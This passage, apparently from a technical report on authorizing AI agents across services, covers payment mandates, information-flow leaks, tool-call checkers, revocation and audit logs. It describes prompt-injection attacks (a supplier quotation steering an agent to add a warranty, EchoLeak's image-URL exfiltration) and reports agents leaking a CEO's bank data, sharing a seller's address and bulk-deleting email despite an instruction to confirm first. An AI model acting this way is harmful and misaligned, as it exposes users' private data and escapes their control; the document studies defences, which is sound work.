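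Whoever keeps count of the spending also has to see all of it. Acme's payment processor sees only payments to Acme, so it couldn't enforce a total across two suppliers. The bank that issued the card sees every charge and normally reduces the available credit as soon as it approves one, before the money moves. If the employer's bank offers virtual cards with their own limits, the employer could give the assistant one that allows $500 a charge and $1,000 a month. This is probably the simplest way to enforce the amounts today, and Acme wouldn't have to change anything. However, the bank wouldn't know whether the assistant had ordered the right printer.

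### What a mandate proves in a dispute

Suppose the printer arrives and the employee doesn't want it. Under AP2's dispute procedure, an investigator verifies both mandates, recomputes the hash of Acme's signed checkout, and confirms that the receipts refer to the same mandates. If these checks pass, the investigator knows that the employee approved certain goods and limits, that the assistant's key signed this order, that Acme offered the printer at this price, and that the order met the conditions.

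The employee never saw the final checkout, however, because the assistant placed the order alone. The records also can't show whether the employee had accurate information when approving the conditions. The assistant drafts the open mandates, so a misleading quotation can affect them before anyone signs. If the quotation's small print leads the assistant to list the extended warranty among the goods, and the employee approves the list without noticing, the warranty will pass every later check.

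Aviv and colleagues found that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted. They identified 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high-risk. No complete public deployment existed, so they built their own test system and used it to demonstrate attacks covering all eight. Misleading an agent before anyone signs scored 7.2 out of 10, while replaying a mandate scored 6.3 with one agent and 6.7 with several.

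The attack on the warranty order would work whatever its score, but the ranking depends heavily on how Aviv and colleagues weighted the risks. On the conventional severity scale, replay scored 8.9 and misleading the agent scored 8.3. Misleading the agent ranked higher only after they averaged in agent-specific factors, such as autonomy and unpredictability.

AP2 supplies evidence that card networks can use, but it does not specify who bears the loss or how disputes are handled. Existing rules therefore apply, although they were written with people in mind.

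In the United States, federal law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50. Use counts as unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The employee gave the assistant authority to buy, so a foolish order within the mandates probably wouldn't count as unauthorized. An employer with ten or more company cards may have agreed to different liability terms with its bank.

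Under card networks' own dispute rules, a cardholder can generally dispute a charge if the goods never arrive or don't match their description, and the shop normally bears the loss if the cardholder wins. The shop also usually pays for online fraud, but the loss often moves to the bank if the bank has authenticated the cardholder.

| What went wrong | What the AP2 records show | Who probably bears the loss at first |
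|---|---|---|
| Acme sent a different printer | The signed checkout names the LP-40 | Acme |
| The assistant chose an unsuitable printer | A valid order within the limits | The employer |
| The quotation misled the assistant about the warranty | A valid order that includes the warranty | The employer, which may have a claim against Acme |
| Two simultaneous orders exceeded the budget | Two valid orders that together break a condition | Unclear, because AP2 assigns no liability for a missed check |

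An employer that loses money because the assistant chose badly might recover it from the assistant's developer, depending on their contract. Blackburn and colleagues warn that their system can't protect an authorized person who is deceived about an invoice, and that its records don't by themselves determine liability.

A valid mandate may therefore help Acme more than the employee if Acme's own quotation caused the mistake. AP2's mandates don't include the quotation that misled the assistant, so the employer should keep a copy. Otherwise, the records will show only an order that the employee appears to have wanted.

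## When every permission is valid and the action is still wrong

Suppose the assistant opens the budget sheet and then drafts the reply to Acme, mentioning that $340 remains for printers this quarter. Google served the file and Microsoft stored the draft, each for an application with a valid token, and a dollar figure is normal in a business letter. But nobody authorized the assistant to put budget information from a private spreadsheet into a message for the supplier.

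Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to open a document doesn't necessarily include permission to pass it on. An ordinary OAuth grant can't express this distinction because it covers one service, and passing the document on involves two.

The number of such routes grows quickly. An agent that can read and write at n services can carry data from each of them to any of the other n − 1, which makes

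n(n − 1)

directed flows. The assistant works with Outlook, Google Drive and Acme's shop, so there are six.

| From | To | Does the task need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook | Acme's shop | Yes, for the product and price in the quotation |
| Google Drive | Acme's shop | Only to decide whether the price fits |
| Acme's shop | Outlook | Perhaps, for an order number in the reply |
| Google Drive | Outlook | No |
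| Outlook | Google Drive | No |
| Acme's shop | Google Drive | No |

Google's read-only scope blocks the two data flows into Drive. Four flows remain, including one from Drive to Outlook that the task doesn't need. The $340 got into the draft through that flow.

Eight services have 56 flows between them, although the employee or an administrator approved only eight connections. Most of the 56 are harmless, and read-only grants remove many of them. The formula leaves out flows inside a single service, such as copying a colleague's confidential message into the draft for Acme.

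### Leaks with and without an attacker

Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, used Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. In autumn 2026, the agent posted a "monthly financial audit" in a Slack channel for his company's executives. *Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the post gave Mac's personal bank balances and itemised his spending, including septic drains for a home gym. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reports that the leak came after agents shared one cloud computer.

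There was no attacker. The agent could see Mac's balances and post in Slack, and it combined the two. It posted under Mac's name, so Slack couldn't have applied a rule for agents.

A similar accident happened to Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto who let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, reports that Muse agreed to a sale, gave the buyer Robb's home address and told the buyer that Robb was home, without his knowledge. A stranger turned up outside the house late at night. Sellers give buyers their address, so a blanket ban on sharing it would make the agent useless for this job. Robb would have wanted to decide when to share it and with whom.

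Giving the agent its own accounts prevents some of these accidents. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* describes an agent for shared Slack channels that has its own account in each system instead of using employees' credentials. An administrator decides what those accounts can reach, so nobody can use the channel to open a colleague's private documents. An agent set up this way would not have had Mac's bank login unless someone had deliberately added it. But everyone in the channel can use whatever access the administrator grants.

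In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for mail and office documents. An attacker could send an employee an email with instructions hidden in ordinary-looking text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot might retrieve that email along with internal files, follow the instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image. The employee's browser would then send the details to the attacker when it tried to load the image, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim published it, and said it knew of no affected customers.

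An earlier flaw in Slack's AI search worked in much the same way, except that the user had to click a link. Willison describes how a planted message could make the search answer with a link to "reauthenticate" that contained the user's secret key. Slack replied that the information in the researchers' first demonstration came from a public channel, but nobody had disputed the permission to read it.

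Microsoft ran the mailbox, the files and the assistant involved in EchoLeak, so the failure can't be explained by different companies each seeing only part of what happened. A single company can also miss a harmful combination of steps if it checks each step separately.

Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for a combination that Tech Policy Press explains as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Here the budget sheet is the private data, Acme's quotation is the untrusted content, and the assistant can communicate externally by replying. Removing any one of the three stops this kind of attack. The employee could, for example, set a maximum price and keep the budget sheet closed to the assistant. Blocking untrusted content wouldn't have helped Mac, though, because his agent went wrong without any.

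### Rules on calls and their arguments

One defence is to inspect what the assistant puts into each call. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a checker that sits between an agent and its tools and compares every call with a list of rules. For the employee's task, the rules might look like this in simplified notation:

```
allow search_mail   when sender == "sales@acme.example"
allow read_sheet    when file == "printer-budget"
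allow place_order   when shop == "acme" and item == "LP-40"
                         and total <= 500
allow create_draft  when to == "sales@acme.example"
```

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Rules can also forbid calls, and those take precedence.

Few people would write such a list for every errand, so a language model drafts it from the user's request, before any outside text can influence it. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

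A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy must not allow any call that the old one blocked. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, searches for such a call. If it finds one, the change needs approval.

When the assistant reads in the sheet that $340 remains, the model can lower the limit in the third rule from $500 to $340. The change takes effect at once because the old limit already allowed every order that the new one allows. This turns "if the price fits" into a rule that Progent can enforce, which the purchase mandates in the previous section couldn't do. If the small print in Acme's quotation leads the model to add the extended warranty to the permitted items, the solver finds an order that the old rules blocked, and Progent holds the change for approval.

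Progent would let the budget figure through in the reply, because the last rule restricts the addressee but not the text. A rule against the number 340 wouldn't help much, since the assistant could write "three hundred and forty". Three $400 orders would also pass before the limit drops, because each rule checks one call at a time.

Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within what the task requires. If the employee had asked for the best label printer under $500, a misleading quotation could win the order without breaking a rule. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that malicious tool results may lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver detects any loosening and a person has to approve it, so the second objection now mainly concerns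 whether that person will refuse.

### Checking where a value came from

Sometimes the correct argument for a tool call is in a document that the agent hasn't read yet. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and a malicious message elsewhere supplies a different account number. The tool and the amount are the same whichever account the agent pays. Progent could narrow its rule after the agent reads the bill, but a language model would have to pick the right account from everything the agent had seen. ToolFence instead records where the account number came from.

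It works roughly like this:

1. A language model that sees only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions writes a contract. The contract lists the permitted tools and effects, the allowed source of each sensitive argument, the order of the steps and a budget.
2. ToolFence turns the contract into a Petri net, a diagram in which a step can happen only when the tokens it requires are in place. The user's request creates a token for paying the recipient named in the bill.
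3. Data from tools goes to a separate part of the net. It can supply the account number but can never create a permission.
4. When the agent proposes a payment, ordinary code checks the arguments, their sources and the remaining budget. An approved payment uses up its token, so the agent can't repeat it.

An agent sometimes needs a step that isn't in the contract, such as searching a drive for the right attachment. A separate model then judges whether the step is necessary and can add it to the contract. This is more practical than stopping the work, but it means a language model is again involved in deciding what the agent may do.

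Acme's quotation is a difficult case for ToolFence. In the bill example, the false account number comes from the wrong document, but here the instruction to buy the warranty is in the document the employee told the assistant to use. If the contract takes the list of goods from the quotation, the warranty has a valid source. ToolFence would stop the purchase if the contract allowed only one item, or if it took the product from the employee's previous order, which is a reasonable reading of "reorder".

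The budget figure in the reply is also hard to catch this way. An account number can be traced to one document, but the assistant writes the reply after reading both the quotation and the sheet. ToolFence's permissions alone can't enforce the monthly limit, because they are created fresh for each task. Something that outlasts the task has to keep the $1,000 total, such as the verifier that reserves money for each order.

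### Labels that restrict where data may go

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, puts restrictions on the data itself. It uses two language models. One sees only the employee's instruction and writes a short program:

```
quote  = find_mail(sender="acme")
price  = extract(quote, "unit price")
budget = read_sheet("printer-budget")
if price <= budget:
    place_order("acme", "LP-40", price)
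create_draft("acme", write_reply(quote))
```

The other model carries out "extract" and "write_reply". It reads the quotation but can't call any tools. The small print could make it return a wrong price or a strange sentence but couldn't add a second item to the order, because the program was complete before the quotation was opened.

An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and the people who may read it. A value made from two others keeps the restrictions of both:

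readers(a and b combined) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

Suppose the employee and Acme may read the quotation, and the employee and the finance team may read the budget. Only the employee may read a text based on both documents, because only the employee is on both lists. If the program had used the budget to write the reply, the interpreter would have stopped it from creating a draft addressed to Acme, no matter how the model phrased the budget figure.

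Labels would also work in Mac's case. If his balances are labeled "Mac only" and the channel has ten members, the post fails, whether the cause is an attack or a mistake. But the label has to stay with the data at every step. If agents share a computer, one might save the balances in a file and another might later read it as ordinary text, without the label. Similarly, once the assistant stores a draft in Outlook, another agent that opens it won't see CaMeL's labels unless Microsoft stores them and passes them on.

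The employee's task itself also leaks a little information. Acme receives an order only if its price fits the budget, so it learns something about the budget from each order. A salesperson could estimate the budget by raising the price a little each time until the orders stop. A system that blocked every such inference would have to refuse the order, making the task impossible. Somebody therefore has to write an exception that lets Acme learn whether its price was acceptable but not the figure in the sheet.

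Several later systems check an agent's call history. As described in Zhou and Zhang's survey, VIGIL checks the order of events and the flow of values between calls, and Bounded Agents keeps a session history so that it can refuse prohibited combinations. A simple rule would forbid messages to outsiders once the assistant has opened the budget sheet. That stops the leak but also blocks the harmless reply the employee asked for. Labels avoid this problem because they let the system distinguish a reply based on the budget from one that isn't, but the system has to track every value.

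Prudentia, also in the survey, shows the labels to the planning model so it can choose a plan that needs fewer approvals. For the employee's task, that model might draft the reply from the quotation alone.

### What the experiments measured

AgentDojo, the main benchmark for these defences, simulates banking, Slack, travel and office work, and plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. A second benchmark, ASB, has ten scenarios.

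| Defence | Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without it | Attacks that succeeded with it | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | Completion maintained |
| Progent, first policy only | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 2.5% | Completion maintained |
| Progent | ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% | Completion maintained |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% | 0% | Completion 2.0 percentage points lower |

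Li and colleagues also tested ToolFence on ASB and two other benchmarks, one with poisoned tool descriptions and one with attacks that unfold over many steps. Across the four benchmarks and four language models, ToolFence had the lowest or joint lowest attack success in 15 combinations of benchmark and model. It was also much faster than CaMeL, with a running-time overhead of 1.63× compared with 12.95× on the subset of tests they timed.

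GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Qwen3-max from 2025, so a current agent would probably have different baseline figures. The two AgentDojo results also don't show whether Progent or ToolFence works better, because they come from different models.

In Progent's main tests, Shi and colleagues had the system accept every request for broader permissions, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% result therefore came from the language model that wrote the rules, which seldom proposed anything harmful, and not from the solver's guarantee. This is encouraging for users who approve requests without reading them. But an attacker who knew about Progent would try to mislead the model into writing harmful rules, which a careless user would then approve.

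More generally, attacks fixed in advance can't show how a defence holds up against someone who has studied it. Even the multi-step attacks, which an automated attacker had refined, were fixed before the test. An attacker who knew that an employer used ToolFence would put the instruction in the document the employee was going to name, as Acme's small print does. The 0% also counts only attackers' successes, so it would not change if an agent posted its owner's bank balances unprompted.

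### Approving the exact operation

Rules and labels can cover only what somebody thought to express. A person can notice other problems, such as that the company already owns three label printers or that a buyer seems odd. An approval, which is a person's explicit confirmation of one particular action, uses that judgment, but only if the agent then does what the person approved.

SUDP, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, ties the approval to a standard description of the operation. For the order at Acme, the description might contain:

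```
operation: place_order
shop:      acme
item:      LP-40
quantity:  1
total:     200.00 USD
```

The employee approves this description, and a custodian that holds the login for Acme's shop carries out the matching operation. If the assistant asks for the printer and the warranty instead, the custodian refuses because the request no longer matches the description. A closed purchase mandate does much the same for a payment, but approving a description could also work for sharing a file or deleting a message.

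Keeping the login away from the agent also prevents outsiders from stealing it through the agent. Krebs on Security (2026) describes this risk in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. The penetration tester Jamieson O'Reilly warned that if the owner leaves OpenClaw's web interface exposed, outsiders can read every credential the agent uses.

OpenClaw also shows why the check has to be outside the model. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, had told it to "confirm before acting". TagTeam's *How AI Assistants Are Moving the Security Goalposts* recounts that OpenClaw began deleting her email in bulk anyway, and that she had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone. Her instruction was only part of the model's input, and the model could fail to follow it. A custodian or gateway would have blocked the deletions until she approved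 them.

*NOMOS* (2026), which turns an organisation's written policies into checks on tool calls, ignores anything the agent says about approval. An injected sentence such as "the user has approved this transfer" therefore has no effect. Each confirmation works once, so an agent that retries after a failure needs a new one. This prevents duplicate orders only if the employee knows whether the first order went through.

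Even when the description is exact, the employee may make a bad decision. They may overlook the warranty in a mandate and approve it, and a "$340" in a polite draft is just as easy to miss. It would help if the screen showed that the draft used data from the budget sheet, which would require something like CaMeL's labels to track where the data came from.

### How often to ask

South's warning that people approve requests by reflex also applies here. Li and colleagues write that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts, and regard this as a weakness of human approval. It may well be one, but most requests are legitimate, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove it.

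If one of a hundred prompts is harmful, a careful user who refuses only that one and a careless user who refuses only a harmless one by accident both approve 99% of the prompts. To tell them apart, researchers would have to plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many of each kind people approve.

Fewer prompts should help. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval, because the solver let through every change that merely narrowed the rules. A rare prompt also gives the user some information, since it means the assistant is trying to do something its rules don't cover.

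Malhotra (2026), in *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, suggests how to choose the actions that still need a person. Malhotra, who works at Anthropic, would replace most yes-or-no permissions with budgets that take account of quantity, speed and how easily someone can notice and reverse a mistake. Agents could then work freely where errors are obvious and cheap to fix, and people would approve the quiet, exceptional actions. The employee's task might divide up like this:

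| Action | Ask the employee? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the quotation and the budget sheet | No | The harm comes from where the data goes next |
| Create the draft | No | The employee reads it before sending |
| Order one LP-40 within the limits | No | The loss is small, and Acme may take the printer back |
| Add anything else to the order | Yes | The employee never mentioned it |
| Share the budget sheet outside the company | Yes | Nobody may notice, and the recipient can keep a copy |

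Sharing Robb's address belongs with the last row of the table. Muse could have negotiated the keyboard's price on its own and asked Robb only once, before giving a stranger his address.

Each company would still see only its own part of the task. Fortune (2026) published a proposal to give every task a short-lived reference that accompanies the agent's calls to the companies involved. A signed record would tie the reference to the rule the user approved, and a shop would check that rule before accepting an order. The reference would grant no rights. For the Acme order, this is close to a purchase mandate. For the reply, Microsoft would learn that the draft belonged to the same task as a file request at Google, but not that the $340 came from that file.

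## Withdrawing permission and tracing what was done

An action may come some time after any of the checks described so far, and the reasons for allowing it may change in between. If the assistant gets its token for the budget sheet at 2 p.m., then by 2:30 the employee may have moved to another department, a colleague may have stopped sharing the sheet, or the employee may have cancelled the order while a second agent is still working on it.

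If a system checks a permission at time c and the agent uses it at time u, the gap between check and use is u − c. The use is wrong if someone withdraws the permission at a time w in between:

c < w < u

Whether anyone notices depends on what changed.

| What changed | Which check could notice | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague unshared the sheet | Google Sheets, when it looks up the sharing settings on the next call | Nothing new, but the assistant keeps what it has already read |
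| The employee changed jobs | The identity provider, when the assistant next needs a token | Whatever the current token and the old sharing settings allow |
| The employee cancelled the order | None, unless someone passes the cancellation on | The whole task |

The cancelled order is the hardest case because every token and sharing setting is still correct. Only the reason for using them has gone.

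### Ways to close the gap

The token in the earlier example expires at 3 p.m. If the employer withdraws the assistant's permission at 2:10 and Google Sheets checks only the token's signature and fields, the token still works for another 50 minutes because the withdrawal changes neither. At ten calls a minute, the assistant could make 500 more calls.

Cancelling the refresh token doesn't help with those 50 minutes, because it only affects what happens after 3 p.m.

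| Method | How long the assistant keeps access after 2:10 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A 60-minute token and nothing else | 50 minutes | The long wait |
| Five-minute tokens | At most 5 minutes | Twelve times as many token requests |
| Asking the issuer on every call | Until the next call | An extra request each time, and failures when the issuer is down |
| Asking the issuer, but reusing each answer for 2 minutes | At most 2 minutes | A smaller version of the same gap |
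| A pushed event that arrives after 30 seconds | About 30 seconds | Both companies must support it, and a lost event leaves the full 50 minutes |

To check with the issuer, the resource server sends the token to the authorization server, which reports whether it is still active. OAuth calls this introspection, though Kasselman and colleagues remark that the word usually means nearly the opposite.

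Introspection works well inside one company but often misses a withdrawal made at another. If the assistant obtained its access token with an ID-JAG from Okta, Google still issued that token. Google Sheets would therefore query Google's own authorization server, which may have no record that the employer withdrew permission at Okta unless someone sends it that information.

The Shared Signals Framework (SSF), from the OpenID Foundation, standardises how. One company, the transmitter, sends signed events to another, the receiver. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events about sessions, credentials and devices, and a companion profile, RISC, covers compromised accounts. Tulshibagwale (2025), in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*, reports that all three became final on 2 September 2025, after more than six years of work.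 With readable names, an event that ends the employee's session might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "employer-okta",
  "aud": "google",
  "jti": "e-5521",
  "iat": 1796307000,
  "sub_id": { "format": "email",
              "email": "employee@employer.example" },
  "events": {
    "session-revoked": { "event_timestamp": 1796307000 }
  }
}
```

Google would check the signature, find the account and end its sessions. Kasselman and colleagues also want receivers to discard cached tokens and decisions, or at least to check the policy again before allowing more access. But this event identifies only the employee, so Google couldn't use it to stop one misbehaving assistant without also stopping the employee's other tools.

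It makes sense to use short-lived tokens alongside pushed events, because they limit the damage when an event gets lost. If the token lasts a day, the assistant keeps its access until the token expires. SGNL, a company that sells access management, argues that pushed events make short-lived tokens unnecessary, but that seems too optimistic when the events are sent between companies.

A final specification also doesn't show that any particular service acts on the events. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale and Deshpande, 2026) sets out what products must support to exchange these events, but it was still a draft in February.

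Microsoft does something similar inside its own cloud. Exchange Online and SharePoint can refuse a token within minutes after an administrator disables the user's account in Entra, if the client software supports the feature. Microsoft runs both sides, so this isn't evidence that Outlook would act on an event from Okta. Google sends RISC events about Google accounts to applications that let people sign in with Google, but to protect the budget sheet, Google would need to receive events from outside. An employer shouldn't count on either company to act on outside events about an agent until the employer has confirmed that it does so for the mail or files concerned.

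Card payments need the framework less, because the bank normally decides on each charge separately. If the employer blocks the assistant's virtual card at 2:10, the bank can refuse a charge at 2:11. The purchase mandates, however, don't expire until 31 December, and Acme could accept an order under them until then unless someone tells it that the employee has changed their mind.

### Chains of agents

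Suppose the purchasing assistant and a finance assistant use the same spreadsheet agent, which uses a chart agent. If the employee withdraws the purchasing assistant's delegation to the spreadsheet agent, should the spreadsheet agent stop?

Under the rule proposed by Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, it should not. An agent keeps its access while at least one valid path of delegations leads to it from a trusted starting point, and here the path through the finance assistant is intact. If G is the whole graph of delegations, e is the withdrawn one, and reach(G) is the set of agents with a valid path, the agents that lose access are

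T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

In the example, this set is empty. A simpler system that stops everything downstream of the withdrawn delegation would shut down both the spreadsheet agent and the chart agent, and the finance department would lose a tool it was entitled to use.

The opposite mistake happens when agents belong to different companies. If the chart agent belongs to another company and got all its authority through the purchasing assistant, it should stop. An employer that withdraws access only from its own agents would leave it running.

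Withdrawing several delegations at once is also easy to get wrong. If both assistants' delegations to the spreadsheet agent are withdrawn, a system that checks each withdrawal separately will find the other delegation still in place each time and leave the agent's access intact. Liu and colleagues found that in about 21% of cases on random graphs, this method missed at least one agent that should have lost access.

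Liu and colleagues also replayed 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for agents. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another valid path, VERA preserved the agent every time, while stopping everything downstream never did. These results follow from how the two methods work. A more informative finding is that 13 of the 25 combinations of workflow and input contained an agent with more than one source of authority, although the researchers designed the workflows.

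The rule suits cases where either source of authority is enough. If the employer requires approval from both purchasing and finance, losing one should stop the agent, and the formula would have to change. VERA also determines only who should lose access and leaves delivering the news to another system. For that system, Liu and colleagues suggest budgeting for the calls an agent can make on outdated authority:

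v × (TTL + δ)

An agent could make up to v × (TTL + δ) calls after its permission is withdrawn, where v is the number of calls it makes per minute, TTL is how many minutes a service relies on its stored information, and δ is how many minutes the withdrawal takes to arrive. For example, an agent that makes ten calls a minute could make 60 more if the service refreshes its information every five minutes and the withdrawal takes one minute to arrive.

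### Work already under way

VERA lets the spreadsheet agent keep working for finance, but the agent shouldn't use finance's authority to finish the cancelled price comparison. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, would let shared work continue only after the system explicitly switches it to a permission that is sufficient by itself and doesn't depend on the withdrawn one.

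Stopping the assistant may not stop the order. The assistant might have queued the order at a separate purchasing service before the employee cancels the task. Even if the authorization server then revokes the token and the assistant's program exits, the purchasing service can still place the order because it has already accepted the job. Under both MCP and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, cancellation is a request and doesn't guarantee that the underlying work has stopped.

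Zhu and Wang propose a stricter procedure:

1. The system retires the authorization behind the task, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it.
2. Each service puts up a fence, a check at the point where it commits an action. Beyond that point it refuses anything that depends on the retired authorization.
3. Each service accounts for its remaining tasks, credentials, reservations and queued messages. The system matches messages that one service sent with those another received, so that none is missed in transit.
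4. A verifier reports that the authorization can cause no further actions, that it still can, or that the evidence doesn't settle it. A timeout never counts as success.

In tests without real providers, a scheduled action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only retired the authorization. It was blocked in two runs with fences, one with a restart and one with an outdated process.

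The tests are small, but the reasoning behind the fence doesn't depend on them. The method is hard to put into practice because every service has to take part. If Acme's shop offers no fence, no final receipt and no way to check for pending orders, the verifier can only report that the outcome is unknown, though this is still more useful to the employee than a message saying "task cancelled".

### What the agent picks up along the way

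An agent can also gain permissions that nobody gave it at the start. Suppose the LP-40 comes with a free online account for monitoring the printer, and the assistant signs up. The account's API key also allows automatic orders of label rolls. The employee authorized buying a printer but not these orders. Withdrawing the assistant's mail and document tokens would leave the new key active, because it is independent of them.

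Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, separate getting such a resource from being allowed to use it. Their design has six stages:

propose → reserve → dispatch → quarantine → resolve → activate

The first three cover the purchase or sign-up, including setting aside any money it needs. When the key arrives, a broker places it in a vault that the assistant can't open. A resolver then asks the provider what the key actually allows, which may differ from the product description. The broker activates the key only if those permissions fit the task's limits. The assistant receives only a reference to the key, and the broker checks each use again just before it takes effect.

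A spending limit can't replace the last three stages. In one example, an agent may spend $20 on a single isolated, read-only computer in the cloud. The payment and delivery are correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential. In another, an agent spends nothing but signs up for four free workers under different names when the task allows only one. Limits can also cover combinations of credentials, so that an agent may hold one for reading sensitive data or one for publishing outside the company, but not both.

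A refund does not revoke the key, which may still be used to order label rolls after the employee returns the printer and Acme gives back the money. The design therefore counts the key as active until the provider confirms that it has destroyed the key or permanently blocked its use.

Zhu and Wang proved eight safety properties, including that acquired resources can't extend an agent's authority beyond the task's limits. The proofs assume, among other things, that every acquisition and use passes through the broker and that the provider's evidence is authentic. In tests with five kinds of resource, the rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Another test connected MCP to Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones started an unauthorized container.

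Zhu and Wang specified these cases in advance, so the cases are better evidence that the rules work as intended than that they would handle an unfamiliar provider. Acme would have to report accurately what its key allows. If its report is missing or ambiguous, the key stays in quarantine, which is safe but leaves the employee without printer monitoring. A complete but wrong report could still get the key activated, because the design relies on the provider's evidence.

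### What withdrawal cannot undo

| What the assistant did | What withdrawal changes | What is left to do |
|---|---|---|
| Created the draft | The assistant can no longer edit it | Delete it |
| Read the budget sheet | The assistant can't read it again | Ask the developer to delete stored copies |
| Sent the budget to Acme by mistake | Nothing | Ask Acme to delete it, without being able to check |
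| Paid for the printer | No further payments | Return it and request a refund |
| Opened the monitoring account | Nothing, if the key is separate | Close the account and confirm that the key no longer works |

The copied budget is the hardest entry to deal with. Zhou and Zhang point out that a cached result can remain after access to its source is lost. The assistant may keep the figure in its memory, in a summary or in a file it passed to another agent, and Google can't reach any of these copies. Labels like CaMeL's could help find them if every system involved had kept the labels.

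A refund is a second payment in the opposite direction. It restores the money but doesn't erase the first payment, and Acme may refuse it or charge for the return.

The best time to recheck permission is therefore just before an irreversible action. Rechecking the employee's permission before each read would slow the assistant down for little benefit, but checking that the order still stands immediately before paying takes almost no time.

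### Piecing together what happened

When something goes wrong, the employer needs to know who did it and whether the permission was still valid at the time. No company saw the whole task, and each could record only the part it saw, so the answer is spread over several sets of records.

| Company | What its records can show | What could link them to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The employee, the assistant's agent identity, the message it opened, the draft it created | The employee's account and the time |
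| Google | The employee, the chat application, the file it opened | The employee's email address and the time |
| Acme | The customer account, the goods, the price | The order number and, with AP2, the hash of the checkout |
| The bank | The card, the merchant, the amount | The amount, the time and the merchant's reference |
| The assistant's developer | The instruction, the model's output, every tool call | Potentially all of the above |

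The records each platform keeps, and how long it keeps them, depend on the product and the contract, so the employer should find out before it needs them.

Kasselman and colleagues require each log entry to record at least the agent, the user it acts for, the resource, the action, the decision, the time, an identifier that links related entries, and any risk assessment that influenced the decision. They also require a record of each withdrawal and its cause. Without the time of withdrawal, an investigator couldn't tell whether the assistant read the sheet before permission was withdrawn at 2:10 or during the 50 minutes afterwards.

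The linking identifier is the field most likely to be missing, because Microsoft, Google, Acme and the bank would all have to accept the same one. Transaction tokens, another OAuth extension, carry such an identifier between the internal services of one company. Between companies, the task reference from the previous section could do the same job, but a service should treat it only as a clue, because a misled assistant could attach the reference of a different task.

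Without a shared identifier, the investigator has to match accounts and times. If Microsoft records that the assistant opened the quotation at 2:02, Google records that it opened the sheet at 2:03, and Acme receives the order at 2:04, the connection is fairly clear.

When an agent impersonates an employee, Google's log entry names only the employee, who would leave the same trail by working with a mailbox and a spreadsheet open side by side. The entry therefore can't show which of them acted. A shared task reference wouldn't settle the matter, because nothing in Google's entry would prove that an agent had sent the reference. The remaining evidence is the developer's own log, and the developer may be the party the employer wants to hold responsible.

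Kasselman and colleagues require records that reveal tampering. One common method adds to each entry a hash that also covers the previous one:

hₙ = SHA256(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

If the developer later alters an entry, every hash after it changes, so anyone who kept a copy of a later hash can detect the alteration. The method can't reveal an action that the developer never recorded, so the employer should still compare the log with Google's and Acme's.

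### The new guidance on tokens

On 15 September 2026, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines for protecting identity and access tokens, written with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidelines are voluntary and are meant for federal agencies and cloud providers. *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the main points.

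| Subject | What the guidance asks |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | Issuers should make access and identity tokens valid for at most an hour, and services must reject expired ones |
| Audience | Every token must name its audience, and services must reject any that doesn't |
| Signing keys | Issuers should replace them at least every 90 days for high-impact systems and within a year elsewhere |
| Key storage | Systems of moderate impact or above must keep keys in hardware-backed or isolated storage |
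| Key scope | Each key should work only within the narrowest sensible boundary |
| Logs | Nobody may write tokens, or personal data inside them, to logs |

The rule on logs makes it harder to trace a token through several systems. Kasselman and colleagues suggest recording a token's identifier or hash, which links the entries without giving a thief anything to use.

Much of the guidance concerns signing keys because of two earlier attacks. In one, in 2020, intruders forged sign-in statements at thousands of organisations. In the other, attackers used a stolen consumer signing key to forge tokens that also worked in government systems, and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. Such an attacker could have impersonated any employee or agent, so the emphasis on keys is reasonable.

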